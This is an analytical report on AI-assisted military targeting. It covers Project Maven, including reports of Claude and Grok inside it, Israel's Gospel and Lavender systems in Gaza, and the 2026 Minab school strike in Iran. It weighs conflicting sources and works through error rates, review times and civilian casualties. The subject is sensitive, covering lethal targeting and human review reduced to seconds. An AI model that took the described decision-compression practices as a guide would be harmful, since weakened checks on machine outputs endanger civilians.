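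In the demonstrations, the software draws a yellow box around an object in a video. The user selects it, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user then chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Maven also helps staff prioritize targets, but it isn't clear from the public descriptions how much of that prioritization comes from an algorithm and how much from the officers.

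The number of data sources is better documented. US military officials have publicly cited more than 150, and the journalist Katrina Manson reports in a book that Central Command had 179 in 2024.

#### Language models inside Maven

Language models came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude model on classified networks, and its chief executive confirmed in March 2026 that its products used Anthropic's models. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Claude was among the models in Maven and had become central to the campaign. Central Command's spokesman told Manson on the record that AI screened incoming data and suggested "points of interest" for analysts, but he declined to name any product.

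In June 2026, after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that a second model, a version of Grok made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was running inside Maven. Press reports disagree about what he credited to Grok. The news site Common Dreams attributes the strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran to the Grok model, whereas eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes him as crediting Maven as a whole and praising Grok separately for efficiency. The second reading is safer because Stanley did not say when Grok entered the system, and he made the declaration to support the government's side in a lawsuit involving xAI, where presenting the model as important helped the government's case.

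Batir's description matters most for human oversight. A reviewer can check a yellow box against the picture underneath it. If a language model reports that three weeks of detections show an enemy unit preparing to move, the reviewer has no single picture to check and would have to go through a large share of the detections to verify the claim. In 2023, Palantir published a demonstration of an assistant that proposed courses of action, but the demonstration showed planned features in an invented scenario. It is therefore evidence of what the company intended, not of what officers now use.

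The claims about Maven's speed are the least well supported part of the record. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's image-recognition models, told Manson for her book that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain, which would make it fifty times faster if the gains multiply. The published account doesn't include the steps these figures cover or the baseline used. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no test of either.

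### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven, that 20 soldiers can do work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, comes from Probasco, writing for CSET. She reports that the Corps' targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The 2003 cell dealt with targets that could not wait, and many people regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

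The 2003 cell operated in a war, while the Corps achieved its result in Scarlet Dragon exercises, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. An exercise can test whether the software and procedures work together, but it can't reproduce an enemy who hides, jams signals and sets out decoys, or civilians whose movements nobody planned.

Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets per day, the minutes spent on each or the share that were correct. One of these could improve while another got worse. She gives no data or reference for the comparison. The date is also uncertain, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the result in 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

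The two staff counts may also cover different kinds of people. The phrase "benefitted from" suggests that the 2,000 included many who supported the cell from outside it, while the 20 were only the people in the Corps's cell. Those 20 also had support, from company engineers who sat beside them during exercises and from the people who built and maintained the image-recognition models. If supporters were counted on both sides or on neither, the ratio would probably be smaller than a hundred to one.

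Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors over eight months, and the Corps gave it data from the system. A large saving in staff is plausible because the old method involved copying information between eight or nine systems. But the Corps was a formal partner in the research, and the study aimed to explain how the military managed to build Maven, so it was not an independent trial of how well Maven works.

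Some later papers mistakenly repeat the figure as a hundredfold gain in time. If both cells had handled, hypothetically, 100 targets a day, output would have risen from one target for every 20 people to five targets per person, a hundredfold gain. Each target might still have taken as long to get from the first image to the strike as it did in 2003.

According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that units using the system will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In a cell of 20, this would allow 72 seconds per decision if one person made each, or 36 seconds per person if a second person checked every decision. Many dismissals would be quick, leaving more time for hard cases, but the goal is much closer to decision compression than to giving people more time to think.

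Cutting staff also reduces resilience, because twenty people can't take over the work of 2,000 by hand if the network fails or an opponent corrupts the data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this among the risks.

### Beyond targeting: ammunition and air plans

In *Beyond Targeting* (July 2026), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco ask where else the military could find savings on this scale. They looked for work that needs a lot of data, coordination and staff, and that delays everything else. They chose to study the supply of ammunition to Army artillery and the 72-hour planning cycle for air strikes.

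Ammunition supply has four steps. Staff forecast how much the guns will need, collect reports of what each unit has left, write an order, and plan the trucks and routes. Maven already holds the planned targets, so it could supply the forecast. Collecting stock reports is harder because they are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate, although the Army is working on a digital replacement. With better reports, the software could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to check and send. Planning the trucks and routes would require a live map of road conditions and enemy threats, and Army engineers are developing parts of one.

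For air strikes, the proposal has a safety benefit besides saving time. Planners now keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and secrecy rules and poor connections often force different headquarters to edit separate copies. If new intelligence moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single shared list would remove that error. But a wrong entry would reach everyone at once, so the accuracy of each entry would matter more.

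The software could also help with late changes. The target list closes 36 hours before flying starts, because adding one target may mean moving aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers across the whole plan. An algorithm could work through those consequences and offer planners a choice of revised schedules.

The main evidence that this is feasible comes from parcel delivery. FedEx, UPS and Amazon assign huge numbers of packages to vehicles every day and revise the schedule as new ones arrive, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that assigning weapons to targets is mathematically the same problem. The comparison works well for scheduling but less well for operating conditions, since delivery vans don't come under fire, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that UPS doesn't deliver off-road or in contested areas. Parcel companies also have complete and current data about their vehicles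 and staff, which the US military lacks. The Pentagon identified this weakness in a major defence review twenty years ago, and its logistics and personnel data have improved little since.

The study's account of current delays draws on official manuals, interviews, the authors' own experience and a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers about bottlenecks in air planning. These sources support the claim that the process is slow and laborious. However, nobody has built or tested the proposed tools. The study bases its projection of faster target development on the Corps's experience with Maven, so any weakness in the 20-against-2,000 comparison would also weaken that projection. The study lists seven digital tools that the Air Force has developed or explored for this work, but only one appears to run on live data in real operations centres.

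Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI is unlikely to choose weapons or plan individual missions reliably, and would leave both to experienced people. They want language models to do narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of an order that allies are allowed to read. They mention larger uses, including software that would alert a regional commander to unusual enemy behaviour and suggest ways to deter it, but leave high-level decisions to a later paper. Supporting those decisions would be the most consequential use of AI in an international crisis, and the evidence from artillery and parcels has little bearing on it.

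They also accept that militaries understand the flaws of their present methods better than those of AI, and that they generally lack tools to warn an operator when an AI output is likely to be wrong. Their remedies include training, certification and continuous testing. They still recommend using the new tools in command centres during real operations, so that engineers can learn from the results. This is reasonable for a delivery schedule, which an officer can compare with the old one, but with a list of targets it could mean finding the errors after a strike.

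### Delta and Maven in Ukraine

Ukraine has built its own system, Delta, which combines drone video, satellite images and unit reports on a shared digital map. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put it in the same broad class as Maven because it gathers intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets. Ukrainian forces also use Maven, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*, an article about Poland's plan to buy it. Defence24 reports that Maven combines data from thousands of scattered sensors and identifies ways to stop Russian attack drones. It also claims that Maven lets Ukraine hit most of the drones, but it names no source and gives no interception times with and without the software. Interceptors, guns and trained crews would also affect the result, so the claim can't show how much reaction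 time the software saved.

### How accurate is it?

Accuracy figures for Maven are scarce. In tests reported in the press, the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts from the XVIII Airborne Corps. Its training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. These results predate the current system, which has probably improved, but they still show how the same software could either help or harm a search.

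If both percentages are the share of real targets found, and people and software miss targets independently of each other, analysts who check only what the software has flagged would find about 50 per cent of the targets (0.60 × 0.84), fewer than they would find alone. If analysts searched all the images and the software then added what they had missed, together they would find about 94 per cent, but this would save no time. The first method would still help where analysts would otherwise never have opened most of the images, because it would find about half the targets in them instead of none.

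The figures also leave out false alarms, which matter more for civilians.

Probasco reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it, and that operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. Effective oversight of this kind was probably easier in training, where the organisers know where the practice targets are, than it would be in a war, where a wrong identification may look correct until someone inspects the site.

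The programme also hired MORSE Corporation to test the software continuously, but Probasco's study doesn't include the results. The Pentagon's inspector general has published two reports connected with the project, but they cover how officials managed its contracts and the security of a network its developers used, not the software's accuracy.

The Pentagon has not published Maven's error rates by type of object, terrain and weather, or any test of the language models inside it. It also has not said how long reviewers spend on each nomination or how often they reject one. Even if the rejection rate were public, a low rate could mean either that the nominations were good or that reviewers were approving them without looking. To find out which, an auditor would have to recheck a sample of approved targets using the original images and reports.

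## Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Unlike Maven, it has a publicly reported wartime error rate. Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously in 2024 put the rate at about 10 per cent. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject these officers' account of what Lavender is and how analysts used it.

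The officers described the first months of the war that began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 250. Israel responded with one of the heaviest bombing campaigns of the century.

### What each system does

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other objects as potential targets. The IDF (2024) describes it as a tool that combines separate data sets and points analysts to objects that may have a military use, and says it was first used operationally in 2021. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Gospel draws on hundreds of smaller algorithms, one of which searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. A former military leader told the paper that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Human Rights Watch (2024), citing media reports, says Gospel's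 lists also include the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas.

Lavender assesses people. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli news site Local Call, gave the first detailed description of the system, based on accounts from six intelligence officers. They said the software gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100. It learns which features the records of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad members share, then looks for those features in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists examples, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often.

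Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, which means its training data contain some people whom analysts have marked as militants and many more whom they have not classified. Without confirmed civilians to learn from, the software has little basis for telling a militant from his cousin or from a policeman who phones the same people. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found a similar gap in Gospel's data, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts had judged not to show a target.

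A third tool, which the officers called "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of marked people and alerts staff when a person reaches a certain place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does this, but could not confirm other technical details.

In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Israel has also compared it to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a machine that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants. Human Rights Watch thinks this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. If a separate program produced the scores,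 the denial could be literally true of Lavender, but three people told the Washington Post that Lavender itself produced them.

The military uses many other tools. In 2026 Haaretz reported, citing internal documents, that software on Israel's Hermes drones detected and classified targets in flight and selected what to send to commanders and troops. In September 2025 Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to its cloud services after the Guardian reported that the military used phone calls collected through mass surveillance to identify bombing targets.

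### From a score to a strike

Whether a person is marked depends on their score and on the threshold that people set. In the lecture, the Unit 8200 officer said that his staff rank the results and set the threshold themselves. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". By his account, the number of marked people changed constantly and reached 37,000 at its peak.

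According to +972 Magazine's sources, an officer listened to a suspected junior militant's voice to make sure the person was a man, because the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. B. said this took him about 20 seconds. Someone then added the name to the tracking software. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. When the software showed that the man was at home, staff compared expected civilian deaths with the permitted limit, and the air force bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb to save the more expensive bombs.

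According to these sources, Lavender was at first only an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had marked 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

The IDF describes a different sequence, in which an analyst independently examines the underlying sources, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike after weighing the expected civilian harm in that case. It says that being listed in Lavender is never enough to make someone a target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, since the machine makes the first assessment in both, and considers the vetting that follows the real issue. The IDF is also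 describing its rules, while the officers were describing what they did in particular units and weeks.

### How the claims have held up

The Lavender story relied on six unnamed officers. Two larger investigations followed in December 2024. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Some officers may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the three investigations may not be fully independent.

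| Claim by +972 Magazine's sources | Later reporting | IDF position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Kingsley: officers tried to find tens of thousands of low-ranking militants | Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack |
| About 10 per cent of marked people were wrong | Kingsley: six officers said the databases sometimes held outdated information | The tools reduce errors (no rate given) |
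| Some reviews took about 20 seconds | Washington Post: vetting took from three minutes to five hours, but at times staff only checked that the target was male | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| Officers could risk 15 or 20 civilian lives for one junior militant | Kingsley: a written order of 7 October allowed up to 20 per strike | The rules changed but stayed lawful, and officers assess each strike individually |

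The limit on civilian deaths is the best-supported claim, because Kingsley verified the orders with officers who knew about them. The figures of 37,000 names and a 10 per cent error rate still rest mainly on +972 Magazine's sources. Later works, such as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), often repeat the error rate, but they are not independent measurements of it.

The later reporting also shows that practice varied more than the first account suggested. Some officers told Kingsley that they confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on the listing alone. The Washington Post reported that the military required two pieces of human intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction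 before the war, that it cut this to one when the war began, and that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any.

+972 Magazine's sources also disagree about the timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, which would mean it ended around when the army gave its blanket approval. Another said the list of people to track did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. No public record shows how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked. Kingsley reports that Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions at targets of every kind in the first seven weeks, so it cannot have bombed a separate house for each name in that time.

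### What an error of 10 per cent means

If one in ten of the 37,000 marked people did not belong to an armed group, the list wrongly exposed 3,700 people to attack. The number who died as a result is unknown.

The 10 per cent is a share of the people marked, not of all civilians. The 3,700 people wrongly marked are less than 0.2 per cent of a population of more than two million. As with the launchers among the trucks, even a very low rate of false alarms can produce a 10 per cent error among those marked when the population is large.

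The figure is also imprecise. If the sample contained 300 names and the checkers found 30 errors, sampling error alone would give the error rate a plausible range of about 7 to 14 per cent, or 2,600 to 5,200 of the 37,000.

#### Moving the threshold

The sample's results apply only to the threshold in use when staff drew it. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, so when officers lower the threshold, the people they add are more likely to be misidentified. The numbers below are invented, except for the third row, which matches the reported figures.

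| Names on the list | Wrong names | Share of the whole list that is wrong | Share of the newly added names that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 3% |
| 25,000 | 1,500 | 6% | 8% |
| 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% | 18% |
| 45,000 | 6,750 | 15% | 38% |

An officer who knows that the list is 85 per cent accurate overall may not realise that more than a third of the latest additions are civilians. If B. is right that staff lowered the threshold on slow days, the error rate among the names they added on those days was probably higher than the 10 per cent average.

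#### Who counts as a member

The error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine reports in one passage that they measured "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that 10 per cent of the targets were not in Hamas's military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. The law of armed conflict allows attacks on members of an organised armed group and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. Working for a government ministry does not by itself put someone in either category.

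Suppose that 3,000 of the names counted as correct belonged to police officers and rescue workers with no military role. Under the stricter definition, the list would contain 6,700 wrong names instead of 3,700, and the error rate would be 18 per cent, although neither the software nor the list had changed.

According to a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender, this confusion began in the training data, which included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. The software would have learned to treat their communication patterns as signs of militancy and looked for more people like them. The source objected that this put civilians at risk even if one considered the ministry's employees legitimate targets.

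#### Errors that the check cannot find

A sample check compares the software's answer with a second judgement, so it can find an error only if that judgement rests on better evidence. Suppose a militant gives his phone to his brother, and the database still lists the phone under the militant's name. Lavender analyses the calls and marks the owner. A checker who opens the same database sees the same name and suspicious calls, and confirms the match. B. said that phones passed on to other people caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

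If the checkers found 30 errors among 300 names and missed another 30 for this reason, they would report 90 per cent accuracy when the true figure was 80 per cent. At that rate, the list would hold 7,400 wrong names. Public accounts do not describe what information the checkers had, so nobody outside the military can tell how many errors of this kind they missed. A larger sample would not help, because the fault would recur in every record.

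According to the Washington Post, soldiers obtained photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. This independent check could reveal that the wrong brother had the phone. The Lieber Institute at West Point warns that poor light, movement and awkward angles, all common in Gaza, make false matches more likely. Even a correct match only establishes who the man is, and some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed he was still active in Hamas.

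The check for a male voice could catch a phone that had passed to a wife, but not one that had passed to a son or brother. It also did not screen out any of the civilian men on the list.

Officers told +972 Magazine that they could proceed without being sure about an individual because the list was statistically good enough. That reasoning makes sense for managing a large number of decisions, but it conflicts with the law's presumption that a person is a civilian, because a list that is right about nine names in ten still leaves doubt about each one.

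### Three causes of civilian deaths

Even a perfectly accurate list would not have prevented most of the harm that the officers described. Civilians could die because the military attacked the wrong person, because its rules accepted many deaths around the right one, or because it attacked him at home with his family. A simple formula separates these causes:

civilian deaths = strikes × (share of wrong targets + average number of bystanders killed)

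Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 strikes hit homes, one target in ten is a misidentified civilian, and each strike also kills five bystanders. The strikes would kill 100 misidentified civilians and 5,000 bystanders, or 5,100 civilians in total. Perfect identification would cancel 100 strikes and save 600 civilians, leaving 4,500 civilian deaths. Attacking the same 1,000 people away from home, with an average of one bystander killed per strike, would reduce civilian deaths to 1,100 even if the software were no more accurate.

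#### The rules and the homes

Commanders set the permissive rules. According to Kingsley, the high command issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October, within hours of the attack, that let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and endanger up to 20 civilians each time. Officers also approved a few strikes on senior Hamas commanders that would each endanger more than 100. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and limits of ten or more were rare. In Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, the military says that Israel faced an existential threat and feared an invasion from Lebanon, so it had to carry out thousands of strikes quickly and let lower-ranking officers approve them. From November 2023, the military tightened some rules and halved the civilian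 limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat.

The same order allowed officers to strike ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours. The IDF denies that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and blames Hamas for operating from residential areas. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine agreed that Hamas did this, but said the army also chose to attack men in houses where no military activity took place, because they were easier to find there.

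Two attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, show how much the rules mattered. In 2014 the military phoned his neighbours twice and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 it bombed the house he was visiting without warning, killing him and 20 relatives, including a two-month-old baby. Kingsley does not mention Lavender having any role in the attack. The military knew who al-Najjar was both times, so misidentification cannot explain the difference.

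#### Software that counted the civilians

The limit of 20 also depended on an estimate, and software did affect this part of the risk assessment. According to Kingsley, the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of the residents remained in each. Officers usually assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. One soldier told the Washington Post that his unit's program gave a green light at 25 per cent occupancy or less, and that a green light was enough to pass the building to a commander for a decision.

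If 40 people lived in a building before the war and phone data suggest that a quarter of the sector's residents remain, the estimate is ten people, well under the limit. But if half of those who stayed had no power for their phones, the expected number is really 20, and if a displaced family of 15 has also moved in, it is 35, so the low estimate would allow an attack that the limit was meant to prevent.

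American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November 2023. The estimates were also often hours old. In mid-November the air force tried to kill a man who handled money for Islamic Jihad, seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. He had already left, and the strike killed two women. Eleven officers told Kingsley that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead, so the military had almost no way to compare its estimates with the results.

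#### What the AI enlarged

The software probably affected the number of strikes more than it affected any other part of the formula. Aviv Kohavi, who led the IDF until early 2023, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. His comparison omits how many people produced each total, and by October 2023 about 300 soldiers were working around the clock at the target centre. Still, the military did need many new targets. The air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and five officers told Kingsley that their superiors encouraged many of them to propose a certain number each day.

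Officers described a push for more targets and a loss of checks, which is evidence that the military used the time it saved for decision compression rather than for more thought. As targeting sped up, the supply of bombs eventually became the constraint. A source told +972 Magazine that the army stopped bombing junior militants mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

Commanders had decided to pursue every fighter before they gave Lavender blanket approval, so the software made the policy feasible but did not create it. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* stresses this chain of command and quotes a Human Rights Watch researcher who calls the ways the military uses its systems "human decisions".

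Defenders of the tools doubt that fewer civilians would have died without them. The IDF told the Washington Post that, if anything, the tools had reduced collateral damage and made targeting more accurate. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Without the software, analysts under the same orders might have struck fewer people, or just as many with worse information. No published test compares Lavender's errors with those of human analysts under the same pressure, so the defenders may be right about accuracy.

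Outside analysts mostly reject the claim that the tools made the campaign more precise. Sylvia (2025) concludes that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise finds more evidence of speed than of accuracy. Sylvia acknowledges that the IDF has not let outsiders examine the systems. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who thinks Western armies must adopt such tools, told the Washington Post that the IDF's systems had transformed the pace of targeting but not its quality.

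#### The 2025 dispute over the dead

A classified Israeli military database recorded about 8,900 dead Hamas and Islamic Jihad members by May 2025, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. Compared with the total death toll, this figure implied that at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians.

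Israel Hayom's *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (2025) objected that the list covers only those two groups, leaves out men who joined during the war and counts only the dead whom the military could name. These objections have some merit, because anyone missing from the list counts as a civilian. The two published numbers imply about 52,000 dead. If, hypothetically, 5,000 of the people counted as civilians were fighters, the civilian share would fall to about 73 per cent. The true share could also be higher than the published numbers imply, if the database lists misidentified civilians as militants.

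Neither percentage measures Lavender's accuracy, because both include people killed in ground fighting and in strikes on buildings. Even when a target is correctly identified, most of the dead can be civilians, as when a bomb kills a militant and five of his civilian relatives.

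## The 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a joint air and missile war against Iran. The US military calls its part Operation Epic Fury. The worst known American error came on the first morning, when US missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab that the military's records still listed as a Revolutionary Guard site. This error concerned a building, whereas the argument over Gaza was mostly about how software rates people.

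### The pace, and what Centcom has confirmed about AI

US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week, Manson reported at the time. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The total later passed 13,000. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a largely favourable assessment by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, gives the period as 38 days, while O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives it as one month. The average was therefore roughly 340 to 430 targets a day, and the first day's total was two to three times that.

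These totals measure effort rather than the damage the strikes did to Iran's forces. A compound of six buildings might count as one target or as six.

On the record, Centcom claims that AI plays only a supporting role. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that the tools did not "make targeting decisions". Cooper said in March that AI let his planners do hours or days of work in seconds, according to Defense One (2026). He could equally have been describing a database search or the choice of a target.

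Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, gave the most specific figure of any named officer. He credited AI with getting threat intelligence to the cockpit in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. An aircraft flying at 500 miles an hour covers about 170 miles in 20 minutes, so the old warnings must often have arrived too late. The figure is an estimate by a commander pleased with the technology, and it doesn't measure how many of the warnings were accurate.

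The evidence that AI helped choose targets is less direct. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays two more detailed newspaper reports. According to the Washington Post, the system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them and supplied their coordinates. The Guardian reported that it also recommended weapons based on stocks and past performance, and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If the system did evaluate legal grounds, that function needs the closest scrutiny, because it would start from the same target record as the platform's other functions.

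O'Connor also lists the strike that killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, among those that Maven assisted. The Decoder reports that Israeli missiles killed him, so the American system's contribution is unclear.

#### Claude's part

Manson's anonymous sources said the Claude model inside Maven was central to the campaign, although the government had announced a ban on its maker, Anthropic, hours before the bombing began. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a narrower role for the model, quickly reading and summarising relevant documents. Albergotti also considers language models far from able to make targeting decisions.

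Both descriptions could be accurate. A summary can strongly affect a decision if the officer reads it instead of the file. But the press accounts of suggested targets describe Maven as a whole, so they don't show that Claude proposed any particular target.

### How long could anyone look at each target?

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That would be the time available for each check only if one person or team had to examine all of them in turn. When several teams work at once, the average is:

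review time per target = review teams × hours available ÷ number of targets

Fifty teams working for 24 hours would each have 72 minutes per target. The figure of 50 is illustrative because the actual number of teams is not public.

| Review teams | Time available | Targets | Average review time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 24 hours | 1,000 | 7 minutes |
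| 50 | 24 hours | 1,000 | 72 minutes |
| 50 | 48 hours | 1,000 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 50 | 38 days | 13,000 | 3 hours 30 minutes |

These averages assume that everyone works for the full 24 hours. If the 50 teams worked 12-hour shifts, only 25 would be on duty at a time, and the average time per target would fall from 72 minutes to 36. A commander who had to approve all 1,000 targets personally would have 86 seconds for each if he or she worked all 24 hours.

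Much of the targeting work took place before the war. Albergotti's sources, who include former military leaders, say that Centcom keeps a list of fixed targets that the US has built up over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it. Human reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. This describes usual practice and doesn't establish what the reviewers did in February 2026.

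*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, is the best source on what happened. It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry into the Minab strike. They said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

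This is evidence of decision compression in drawing up lists, but it does not show how long the review of a single target takes. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, but he gave no figure either.

An average checking time also doesn't show when the checks took place. Even an analyst who spent a whole day on a site in 2012 couldn't have seen a wall built a few years later. For a target from an old list, the date of the last check can matter more than how long it took.

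### A base building that became a school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school occupied a two-storey building that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Sources differ slightly on when the school and the base were separated. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (The Week, 2026) says that the grounds belonged to the naval base until 2015. According to the Los Angeles Times, the walls and separate entrances were apparently complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

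The school had a website full of information about its pupils and teachers, and online maps labelled it as a school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that some pupils were the children of Guard officers at the base and others were local children from Minab, where most people belong to the Baluch minority.

The base next to the school was still in use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that maps label the adjoining compound as a Guard cultural complex, with a pharmacy, a gym and a sports field, but also show living quarters for a coastal missile unit about 165 yards from the school. Cooper told Congress in May that the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* (2026). Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand argued in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026)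 that the location shows how the Guard uses civilians as shields.

Even if Cooper is right about the compound, a school next to a military target keeps its legal protection unless someone uses the school itself for military purposes. Because the school and the base were so close, it was more important to know exactly where the base ended.

### The strike and the death toll

The missiles arrived at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the war began. The provincial governor gave this time, and it is consistent with a satellite image from about 15 minutes earlier that shows no damage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. Strikes also hit at least five buildings inside the Guard compound, and The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports at least seven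 explosions along a line of about 325 metres. This pattern looks more like an attack on a list of buildings that included the school than a missile that went off course.

Some press photo captions describe two strikes about 40 minutes apart, which might have left time for someone to notice the error and cancel the second strike. But N.R. Jenzen-Jones, a munitions specialist whom Stewart and Ali consulted for *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, judged that the explosions were simultaneous or nearly so.

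The death counts changed over the following months. The last two rows come from *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, early March | No total | 150 students |
| Iranian state media, early March | 165 | "Many" |
| UN and Iranian officials, late March | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
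| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 |
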